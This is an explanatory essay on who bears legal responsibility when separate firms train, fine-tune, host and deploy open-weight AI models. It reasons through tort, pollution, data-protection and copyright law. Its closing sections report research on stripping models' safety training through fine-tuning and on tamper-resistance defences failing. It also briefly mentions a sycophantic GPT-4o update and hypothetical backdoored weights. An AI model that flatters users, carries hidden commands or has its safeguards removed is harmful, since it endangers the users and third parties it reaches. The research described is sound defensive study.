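# Who is responsible when different parties train, modify, publish and host an AI model

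## Who does what between training a model and running it?

An AI model of the kind that powers chatbots and software agents consists mainly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and, with some skill and computing power, change it. One company may therefore train a model, another alter it, a third store it and a fourth run it for paying customers, sometimes in different countries and without a contract between them. If the model then injures someone, a court has to decide which of these companies pays. Legislators have to decide in advance which company must test the model or report accidents. The answers vary between legal systems, but most depend on some mixture of who had control, who caused the harm and who profited.

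### From pretraining to product

The base developer first pretrains the model by running enormous amounts of text, and often code and images, through it and adjusting the weights until it is good at predicting missing pieces. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives the model an internal representation of its material that is useful for many tasks nobody trained it on. The base developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the computing budget, and decides how much safety training and testing to do before anyone else works with the weights.

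Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that a fine-tuner can do this without knowing how the base developer built the model, and that the base developer may not know the fine-tuning is happening or what it is for. The fine-tuned model can be safer or less safe than the original. The fine-tuner decides which behaviours to add or remove, and whether to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

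The releaser, often the base developer itself, decides whether outsiders get the weights, when, and under what licence. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) shows that licences differ a good deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek allows any modification and any commercial use of its R1 model. Meta lists forbidden uses for its Llama models and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence.

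A repository stores published weights and lets others find and download them. It decides which uploads to accept, what the uploader must disclose and when to take something down. The stored files do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips. A host runs the model and gives others access to it, usually through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. The host decides who gets an account, what to log and what to filter. Some firms do both. Hugging Face, for example, stores models and also runs them, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024).

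The deployer uses the model in a product or in its own work. It writes the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, picks the customers, and decides whether the model may send emails, spend money or only produce text.

### Closed and open-weight models

With a closed model, one company does nearly all of this work. Anthropic trains Claude, keeps the weights, controls the service that runs them and offers its own chat application. Outside deployers can use the model only through the API. Srikumar and colleagues, writing for the non-profit Partnership on AI, think this concentration may simplify accountability, though it leaves outsiders with less to inspect and gives one company more power.

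An open-weight model can pass through six separate parties: base developer, releaser, fine-tuner, repository, host and deployer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does limited damage. A closed developer can arrange all of these itself, but in an open chain each safeguard may belong to a different firm, and no firm can easily check that the others have done their part. This affects capable models too, since the same report puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Partnership on AI's deployment guidance (2024) concludes that several actors should share the responsibility for reducing risk.

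Srikumar and colleagues stress that the steps can run in parallel, repeat or be skipped, and that one firm often fills several of the six roles. For example, the software company Cursor launched a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor chose it after running internal tests of coding knowledge and related skills and considering how well it would run in service. Cursor then continued the pretraining on a data mix dominated by code and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model developed new behaviours during this process, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor says that it occasionally added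 rewards to correct them. Moonshot could hardly have tested for these behaviours, because they arose during Cursor's training.

According to Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI's hosted training and inference platform under a commercial agreement. So Moonshot was the base developer and releaser, Fireworks was the host, and Cursor was both fine-tuner and deployer. Cursor's launch material did not mention Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, and the company confirmed the connection only after users spotted traces of it. Someone injured by Composer 2 on launch day might not have known that Moonshot was involved.

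Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, told users that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That makes it hard to see a fine-tuner as merely adjusting another company's product, although computing power is a poor measure of who is to blame for a particular failure. The share of work done after pretraining may be growing at other companies too. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes the next edition of Bengio's report, notes that developers increasingly seek improvements at that stage.

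### Five companies and a stranger

In a simplified chain, company A pretrains a model and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them, fine-tunes the model and uploads its version to repository R. Host H copies B's version from R and runs it. Deployer D pays H for access and builds a product on the model. The product then harms a stranger who has no contract with any of the five, for example by emptying a bank account or bringing down a hospital's computer network. Perhaps nobody in the chain intended the harm.

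The case is hard partly because the company that knows a model's weaknesses may not control how the model is used. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe that developers know the weaknesses of their models but not the eventual uses, while the businesses that use a model know the use but may not know the weaknesses. They give three reasons why warnings don't reach companies further down the chain: companies keep what they know confidential, a company may not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when one company's work is combined with another's. For example, A might test its model and find it safe, B might do the same with its version, and the danger might appear only when D connects that version to a payment system.

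Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, conclude that no one party should bear the whole burden, because it would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Wang and colleagues accept that responsibility is scattered, but argue that companies at the top of the chain should still bear some of it because they are few, have great market power, and can still control the systems they release. The point about control is much stronger for a closed model than for A, which cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

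### Control comes in layers

It is tempting to ask simply whether A, B or H "had control of the model". Nobel and colleagues argue that the word "open" hides too much, and their argument carries over to "control". They divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open and each of which may be in different hands. Applied to the example, the division looks roughly like this:

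| Component | What it covers | Who controls it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, data centres and electricity | A and B for training, H for running the model |
| Data | Material for pretraining and fine-tuning | A for the original, B for its additions |
| Source code | Programs that train and run the model | A and B for training, H for running |
| Weights | The numbers that result from training | A before publication; afterwards, anyone with a copy |
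| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Usually D |
| Operational controls and records | Filters, moderation tools, logs | H and D |
| Application | Interface, memory, links to other software | D |
| Human layer | Researchers, engineers, people who rate outputs | Each company for its own staff and contractors |

Changing one row can matter even if the others stay the same. Nobel and colleagues recall that xAI once rewrote the system prompt of its chatbot Grok so that it would not avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". In the example, D could cause a similar failure even if A and B had trained the weights carefully.

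Openness in one row is also a poor guide to openness in the next. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten well-known models, most of them from 2025. Six had published weights, but the developers of five of those kept the training data and training code private. None of the ten had public audit logs and performance records from actual use. So B and D can have all of A's weights and still be unable to find out what A trained them on or how the model has behaved in other people's products.

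### Three tests of responsibility

A control test assigns responsibility to whoever could direct the model or prevent the harm. Regulators ordinarily start with this test because, as Reed and colleagues put it, people who have control can answer for what they control. In the example, the test points to H and D, which could have restricted or stopped the service on the day of the accident. But the result depends largely on when control is assessed. Just before publication, A had complete control over whether the chain would exist, and B had the same control over its own version until it uploaded the files.

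Under a causation test, responsibility falls on whoever's act or defect caused the harm. That means B if its fine-tuning produced the dangerous behaviour, and A if the behaviour was already present in the original weights. But the accident would not have happened without something each of the five companies contributed, so the test needs a way to pick out which contributions count. Fine-tuning makes that harder. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can cleanly separate an adapted model into its original parts, and that courts will have to work out, at considerable expense, what each modification changed and how the change relates to the injury. An expert could run A's weights and B's weights on the same inputs and compare the results, which is easier when both sets are public. The comparison would be less useful if the harm came from the way B's changes combined with D's instructions.

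A benefit test assigns responsibility to whoever profits from the activity that caused the harm. In the example, that means D and H, because they charge for the product and for access to the model. A gave its weights away, but it may have gained in other ways. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of Llama as calculated to get outside developers to build on Meta's technology for free, weaken rivals that charged for their models, and make Meta a more attractive employer for researchers. If gains of that kind count as profit, the test also covers A, and the court has to estimate their value, which is difficult.

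All three tests are much older than AI. A legal system can use one to decide who must take precautions and another to decide who pays.

### Before the harm and after it

A duty that applies before harm requires a company to act even if nobody gets hurt, for example by testing a model, keeping records or reporting incidents. A regulator typically enforces it with fines or orders. Liability comes after harm, when the injured person sues and the court may order compensation. A statute could require A to test its model while the courts make D pay for the accident. Wang and colleagues generally want regulators to focus on how AI is used and the consequences rather than on the technical properties of models. They make an exception for some severe risks, partly because compensation after a catastrophe may be inadequate.

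Liability takes two main forms. One is negligence, where the stranger must show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken, and thereby caused the harm. A negligence claim against A will probably fail if A could not reasonably have foreseen what B would do to its model. Wang and colleagues compare the maker of a general-purpose model to a telephone maker, which courts do not hold liable for crimes people organise over the phone.

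Under strict liability, the stranger does not have to prove that B was careless. B might have run every test known to the industry and still have to pay. But the stranger must prove that B's model caused the harm and, in a product claim, usually that the product was defective.

Several companies may be liable at once. Wang and colleagues note that in product liability, the injured person can hold everyone in the chain of commerce liable, and the court leaves the defendants to sort out who ultimately pays. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. That party can then recover the appropriate shares from the others through contribution.

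Suppose the stranger loses $1 million and a court assigns 20 per cent of the responsibility to A, 50 per cent to B and 30 per cent to D. Under joint and several liability, the stranger can collect the full $1 million from D, which can then claim $200,000 from A and $500,000 from B. If B is bankrupt, D must also bear B's share. Some legal systems would instead divide that share between A and D in proportion to their responsibility, so A would pay $400,000 and D $600,000. If each company owed only its own percentage, the stranger would get $200,000 from A and $300,000 from D, and would bear the other half of the loss.

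## What do control, causation and benefit mean in older law?

The older cases on control, causation and benefit concern employees, chemical plants, exploding batteries and pirated records. None of them settles who pays when D's product empties a bank account or brings down a hospital's network. But judges reason from old cases to new ones, and lawyers for A, B, R, H and D would each find some that helped their client.

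### Three kinds of control

"Control" has at least three meanings in law. A company has a legal right to control something if ownership, a contract or a statute entitles it to give orders, whether or not it ever gives any. It has actual control if it makes the decisions, with or without permission. Or it may only be able to prevent harm, like a passer-by who could pull a fire alarm but has no say in running the building.

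Employment law relies mainly on the right to control. An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines an employee for this purpose as someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. A customer who hires an independent contractor normally specifies only the result and so doesn't pay for the contractor's carelessness. There are exceptions, such as unusually dangerous work.

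In the example, no company employs another. A's licence may forbid B to use the model for fraud, but a list of forbidden uses gives A no say in how B prepares its data or runs its training. D buys a service from H and can't tell H's engineers how to do their jobs. D does direct the model itself in great detail, through the system prompt. But a model is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong that an employer would answer for, so the stranger would have to complain about D's own conduct.

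Actual control matters more in American pollution law. CERCLA, a federal statute of 1980, makes companies that owned or operated a polluting facility pay for cleaning it up. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government sued to recover the cost of cleaning up a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The company CPC had owned the plant through a subsidiary from 1965 to 1972. State officials later found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste there. The subsidiary no longer existed by the time the government sued.

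The trial judge held CPC liable, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled senior posts with its own officials. The US Supreme Court thought he had examined the wrong relationship, because a parent company can control its subsidiary without operating the subsidiary's plant. An operator must manage, direct or conduct operations specifically related to the pollution, or make decisions about compliance with environmental rules. The Court sent the case back because one man who worked only for CPC had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. It added that even a saboteur who sneaks in at night to release poisons would count as an operator. The right to control a plant is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make someone its operator.

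By the same reasoning, if A owned every share in B, it would not be the operator of B's fine-tuning merely because it appointed B's directors. A might be the operator if one of its engineers told B to skip the tests for hacking ability. It is harder to say who operates the running service, because H's machines do the computing while D writes the instructions and grants access to the payment system. A court could describe either company as conducting the operation that did the damage.

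European data-protection law gives the most detailed account of shared control. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the "controller", the party that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data (roughly, why and how it is processed). A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) explain that the controller is whoever has decisive influence in fact, unless a statute names one. A contract is useful evidence, but companies can't use one to assign the role as they like. The controller must decide the essential means, such as which data to process and for how long, but the processor may choose the software or the detailed security measures. A party can be a controller without having access to the data.

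The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-210/16* (2018) concerned Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data on visitors and gave the company free, anonymous statistics under non-negotiable terms. The Court treated the company as a joint controller because it set parameters for the statistics, such as the audience it wanted to know about, although the company argued that it had no influence over what Facebook did. A customer can therefore share control of a system it did not build and whose terms it could not change.

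A year later, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited how far such responsibility extends in its *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019). Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked the button. The Court held that the shop was a joint controller of the collection and transmission of the data, but not of what Facebook did with the data afterwards. It also noted that both companies benefited commercially from the transmission. The European Data Protection Board cautions that mutual benefit is only an indication of joint control, and that a company that merely earns a fee for its services is a processor. Joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility.

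Under this approach, D is most clearly a controller of its customers' data, since it decided to offer the product and chose the model. H is probably a processor while it runs the model on D's instructions, but becomes a controller if it keeps the conversations to train its own model. A controlled the processing of personal data in its own training run but, like Fashion ID, probably does not control what happens later in the chain. Dividing responsibility by stage works well for companies that have little contact with each other, but less well when the danger arises from a combination of stages. The Board tells regulators to check whether operations that look separate form one set with a joint purpose, but A and D would be hard to fit into that description because they may never have been in contact.

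R might face more legal risk than it used to. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) concerned Russmedia, an online marketplace where users post advertisements. The Court held that the operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publication, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that the marketplace counts as a joint controller because it processes the data in users' advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and that it cannot use the EU's hosting exemptions to avoid its GDPR duties. A repository of model weights is very different from an advertising marketplace, and controller status governs duties about personal data, not liability for every kind of accident. Still, R could not assume that it lacks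 control just because other people wrote the files.

Being able to prevent harm is usually not enough to make someone liable. Common-law courts have long refused to hold bystanders liable for failing to stop a stranger's wrongdoing, however easy it would have been, unless they had a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on an island training exercise escaped at night and damaged a yacht. The yacht's owners said the officers in charge were in bed at the time. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the owners a duty of care because the officers had custody of the boys. R can delete B's files but has nothing like custody of B, so the stranger would need a further reason why R in particular had to act.

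### Causation

The first question in causation is normally whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The harm would not have happened without D, which connected the model to the payment system. The same is true of B if A's original weights would have behaved safely in the same product.

It is harder to say whether R caused the loss. If B would otherwise have uploaded its files to another repository the same afternoon, H would have found them there and the stranger would have lost the money anyway. R would argue that it made no difference, and the stranger would reply that R actually distributed the files and is not excused by what a rival might have done. When two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house, American courts treat both as causes. It is less clear whether they would, or should, treat a hypothetical second repository the same way.

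Courts use the rule of proximate cause to choose among the many but-for causes. Under the version in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Suppose A carelessly skipped its tests for hacking ability. If the model then hacks a hospital, the damage results from the risk that made skipping the tests careless. If the model instead runs H's chips so hot that they start a fire, A's omission is not a proximate cause of the fire, even if running the tests would have delayed the model's release and so prevented the fire.

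The most contested part of proximate cause in an AI chain will probably be a third party's intervening act. An extraordinary act of this kind can break the legal connection between an earlier mistake and the harm, but it generally doesn't if the risk of that act is what made the earlier conduct careless. The boys in *Dorset Yacht* damaged the yacht deliberately, yet Lord Reid did not think this broke the chain of causation, because they were very likely to try to escape by boat once nobody was watching them.

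Suppose B deliberately removes A's safeguards and publishes a version that will help with bank fraud. A will argue that B is a stranger who committed an independent wrong. Against A, one can argue that people have often stripped the safeguards from open-weight models, so A knew somebody would do this even if it had never heard of B. This argument is stronger when the underlying model is more dangerous, because one foreseeable misuse may then be enough to make A's decision to publish careless. It is weaker if B hid a command in the weights to steal passwords, because A's decisions about safeguards have little to do with that risk.

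Product law has more specific rules for goods that pass through several factories. Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, the maker is liable only if it was substantially involved in integrating the part into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective. A company that sells ordinary valves doesn't have to become an expert in every machine that might contain one. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court held that manufacturers of pumps and valves for warships were not liable for harm from asbestos in parts that other companies had made and sold.

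If a court treats weights as a product at all, A would want to be treated as a component maker. It would argue that it published a general-purpose part, that B and D built something with it, and that A never saw the design. This defence gets weaker if A's staff helped D to adapt the model, as they might under a commercial partnership. Weights also differ from a component such as a valve, which does one thing and which an engineer can examine separately from the machine. A's weights may supply most of what D's product can do, including its capacity to hack, and it isn't obvious what it means for a component with no particular purpose to be defective in itself. For example, writing convincing fraudulent emails on request might be a defect in a banking assistant but a requirement in a tool for training bank staff to spot fraud.

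Manufacturers can also argue that someone substantially changed the product after it was sold. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) imposes strict liability only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, as the maker expected. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine so that the machine could make beads on a string, and a teenage worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not strictly liable, even if the alteration was foreseeable. B's removal of A's safeguards looks very similar to the factory's alteration.

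But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about foreseeable alterations. Courts in many other states don't follow New York, and they keep the manufacturer liable if it should have expected the change. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has its own rule about substantial modification. A's liability may therefore depend a good deal on where the stranger sues. But the first question is whether B's change had anything to do with the accident. If B taught the model Portuguese and the model then emptied a bank account by a method that A's weights already contained, A would have a poor defence even though B had, by most measures, changed the product substantially.

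### Benefit

Courts seldom apply the benefit test in its simple form. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the leading Canadian case on enterprise liability, the defendant made no profit. The Children's Foundation ran two homes for emotionally troubled children, and one of its employees sexually abused a boy who lived in one of them. The Supreme Court of Canada held the Foundation liable even though it had not authorised the abuse.

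Alexi's *Can an employer be vicariously liable for an employee's actions?* quotes the Court's reasoning that it can be fair to make an employer pay for wrongs within the risk that its enterprise creates or makes worse. There must be a significant connection between that risk and the wrong. Another extract published by Alexi makes clear that a coincidence of time and place is not enough. According to the headnote in vLex's *P.A.B. v. Children's Foundation et al* (1999), the judges were satisfied because the job itself required private intimacy with the children and parental power over them.

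This test is easier to state than to apply. Emond Harnden, a Canadian law firm, observes that the judges agreed unanimously on the test but split over a second case they decided the same day. In that case, *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, an employee of a youth club had abused children he met through his work, and most of the abuse took place at his home. A majority of four to three refused to hold the club liable without fault.

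Under *Bazley*, giving the weights away is not automatically a defence for A. A created a risk by publishing them, as a charity would have done. But the Foundation was liable for its own employee, to whom it had given power over children, whereas A gave B a file. The stranger would be asking a court to apply the argument about risk without an employment relationship, which would be a large extension of the case.

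Sellers of defective goods are closer to the example, and courts do discuss their profits. In the California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), Angela Bolger had bought a laptop battery on Amazon's website for $12.30. She said it exploded a few months later and put her in hospital for two weeks. The seller was Lenoge, a Hong Kong company that traded on Amazon under the fictitious name E-Life. Amazon stored the battery, took the payment, posted the battery in an Amazon box and kept $4.87, about 40 per cent of the price. Lenoge never appeared in court, and serving papers on another defendant in China would have taken perhaps two or three years.

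Amazon argued that it only provided a service to sellers. The court held that Amazon would be strictly liable if the battery was defective, whatever its role was called, and gave three policy reasons. Amazon might be the only company an injured customer could realistically reach. It could press its sellers to be safer, and had already suspended Lenoge after a group of safety reports. It could also recover the cost from its sellers, whose contracts required them to indemnify it. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a case about hoverboards, another California court agreed. Snell & Wilmer's *E-Commerce Marketplace Liability* reports that the *Loomis* court looked for a financial benefit from the sale, an integral role in the business and a substantial ability to influence how others made or distributed the product.

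Courts outside California have rejected this approach. In *Erie v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court relied on dictionary definitions of a seller, and in *Eberhart v. Amazon* (2018), a New York federal judge asked whether Amazon had ever held title to the goods. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court likewise refused to treat Amazon as the seller of goods it had stored and shipped, because it had never owned them. Amazon took fees in these cases and in the California case, so profit cannot explain why the results differ.

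D is easily the closest match for the seller in *Bolger*. H has some of the features that mattered to the court, since it takes the payment, runs the model and can withdraw it. The stranger bought nothing, but California has allowed injured bystanders to sue in strict liability since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). R's position is unclear even in California. It attracts users and sets conditions for uploads, as Amazon did, but it may earn nothing from a particular download, and the *Bolger* court expressly declined to decide about other websites.

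The judges also noted that dealers in used goods are not strictly liable for defects unless they rebuild or recondition the goods, which makes them resemble manufacturers. That comparison is unfavorable to B. The stranger may be unable to rely on strict product liability, which in California covers physical harm to people or property but not purely economic loss. Patients whose treatment fails when the hospital's network goes down may have a strict liability claim, while someone whose bank account is emptied probably needs a different claim, such as negligence.

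### Most doctrines combine the tests

Profit was only part of the reasoning in *Bolger*. When Amazon argued that liability requires control, the court replied that Amazon had controlled both the battery and the sale, and that without its acts Bolger would not have been hurt. That single answer contains control and but-for causation, in a case that lawyers often cite for the idea that those who profit should pay. Other doctrines are similarly mixed:

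| Doctrine | Control | Causation | Benefit | Unclear in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability | Right to direct the work | Wrong closely connected with the job | Profit unnecessary; the risk must come from the employer's enterprise | B, if its engineers took daily orders from D |
| Operator of a polluting site | Actual part in decisions about waste | Pollution from the site | Not needed | H computes while D instructs |
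| Joint data controller | Influence on purposes and means | Often, processing impossible without each party | Evidence only | A, whose design limits what later companies can do |
| Maker of a component | Substantial part in integration, unless the component is defective | Defect causes the harm | Not needed | A, if its weights produce most of the behaviour |
| Distributor in California | Influence over suppliers and the sale | Link in the chain of distribution | Fees count, with other factors | R, which may distribute for free |

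Copyright law combines control and benefit more explicitly. A company is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement, even if it doesn't know about it. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963), a chain of department stores let another firm run its record counters, and that firm sold bootleg records. The chain could give orders to the firm's staff and took 10 or 12 per cent of the receipts, so the court held it liable. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and has no say in the tenant's business is normally not liable.

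Both halves have become harder to apply to online services. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), a federal appeals court held that Google was probably not vicariously liable for infringing copies of photographs on other people's websites. Google could end its advertising contracts with the sites, but it could not make them take the pictures down. A is in a similar position after publication. Its licence may entitle it to forbid B's version, but it cannot recall the copy that H is running. H has the right and the means to stop serving the model. Whether it has a direct financial interest may depend on how it charges. A charge for each request ties H's income to infringing requests more closely than a flat monthly fee does.

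In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued an American internet provider over subscribers who shared pirated music, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The federal appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether they infringed or not. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that the Supreme Court then reviewed only the other claim, for contributory infringement. The case therefore left in place the rule that vicarious liability needs both control and direct financial benefit.

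In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed liability for contributory copyright infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the defendant must now intend the infringement, and that a claimant can prove intent only by showing that the defendant induced it or provided a service tailored to it. Many lower courts had previously held a company liable if it knew of particular infringements and materially contributed to them, for example by continuing to serve the infringer. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the ruling as upending decades of lower-court decisions.

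All the justices agreed that Cox should win, but they disagreed on how far the ruling should go. Justice Sotomayor would have kept material contribution as a separate basis for liability, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual-property lawyers.

If D's customers use the model to copy songs and a record company complains to H, H can now keep serving D without becoming a contributory infringer, unless it encouraged the copying or tailored its service to copying. B is in more danger if it fine-tuned the model specifically to reproduce songs. A is fairly safe because its model has many lawful uses, unless it advertised the model for piracy. Companies that can prevent harm therefore have one less reason to do so after a warning, though H might still face a vicarious claim.

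*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it would not bind a court hearing a hospital's negligence claim over a crashed network. H's lawyers would cite it anyway, probably together with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use their ordinary services. The hospital would answer that it is suing H for its own carelessness, and that a claimant in such a case has never had to prove that the defendant wanted the harm.

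## What can each party still prevent, and when?

A hospital that sues H for carelessness has to show what H could have done to keep the network running. The same issue arises for A, B, R and D, and a control test depends on knowing what each party could have done. That changes over time, most sharply on the day A publishes its weights. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer then permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve its safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

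| Precaution | Who can take it | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A; B for data it adds | Lasts in every copy, unless someone teaches the model what is missing |
| Safety training | A, then B | Lasts until someone trains it away |
| Testing before release | A and B, each for its own version | Too late to hold the weights back |
| Release decision | A, then B | Irreversible |
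| Access limits | A, while it alone has the weights | R for downloads, H and D for use |
| Monitoring | A, while it runs the model itself | H and D, for their own users |
| Logging | A, while it runs the model itself | H and D; perhaps nobody for private copies |
| Updates | A and B | Others choose whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | A, while it alone has the weights | R can delete its copy and H can stop its service, but other copies remain |

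### Before publication

A can start preventing harm before it trains the model, by leaving documents about, say, modifying dangerous viruses out of the pretraining data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes precautions at this stage as uniquely durable, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with the developer Z.AI. B receives A's finished weights and cannot redo the pretraining, but it can filter the data it adds.

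Safety training, which comes next, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can undo ordinary safety training cheaply. B may also weaken it by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even well-meant fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. B can therefore check A's safeguards after fine-tuning and repair them if necessary. A can also publish a separate filter that screens requests and answers. Other companies can leave it out, but Tse and colleagues think it still prevents some accidents and gives honest companies something to build on.

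Before release, the maker of a closed model can test roughly the product its customers will use, but A has to consider modified versions that don't exist yet. A can deliberately make its own model more dangerous and test the result. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines did the same for its Inkling models. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and without them, and cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow. If A has measured the gap, it will struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen the removal of its safeguards.

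Besides releasing or withholding the model, A can release it in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of concerns about dual use, meaning that the same abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

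A could also have let B fine-tune the model without giving B the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes this arrangement, in which the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and customers train their versions there with their own data. The provider can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has an interest in recommending it, but the point about control seems right. If A had done this, it could have switched off B's version on the day of the accident. B would have been less independent, since it could not have taken its model to H.

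### After publication

Once the weights are published, most of the remaining control is over particular services rather than over the model. R can ask people to identify themselves before they download. H can refuse customers, screen requests and keep logs. D knows most about its own product, so it may be able to see that the model is about to move money for a customer who never asked for a transfer, while H sees one request among millions. Logging helps H or D notice a pattern, though it doesn't stop an accident by itself. Without logs, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

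People who run private copies escape all of this. Fewer people run private copies of the largest models, because serving or fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk of misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This makes H more important for a trillion-parameter model than for one that fits on a laptop, as long as H's competitors apply similar rules.

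A can still discover some misuse after publication. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for abuse on their own paid services, examine variants that others have posted publicly, and share reports of incidents. A can then warn B, R and H, but it can't make them act on the warning or adopt an update. If A finds a flaw and publishes corrected weights, H will go on running B's version of the old ones. The correction will reach the stranger only after B repeats its fine-tuning on the new weights and H installs the result.

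The difference between closed and open models is clearest when a developer wants to withdraw one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic switched off two of its closed models worldwide after an American export-control order restricted them by nationality, because it couldn't practically apply such a rule on a shared cloud service.

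R can delete B's files, which would prevent new downloads from R but would not affect H's copy. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the repository Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but in July had been hosting more than 6,500 whose labels indicated that someone had stripped their safeguards.

### Safeguards that survive publication

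A would be responsible for much more under a control test if it could build safeguards that last. Researchers have mainly tried either training the finished model to resist later changes or keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

The first approach has worked poorly so far. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with tamper-resistant training, and then applied seven such training methods themselves. They counted an attack as successful only if the model stayed nearly as capable as before, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities poses little threat. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. One training method gave some protection, but the protected model lost more than half of its score on a test of general knowledge. Most of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, but preliminary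 tests on two larger ones, of 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results.

Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence commonly claim that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps in tests by outsiders (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples). A court should probably give little weight to A's claim that its safeguards are tamper-resistant unless somebody else has tried to break them.

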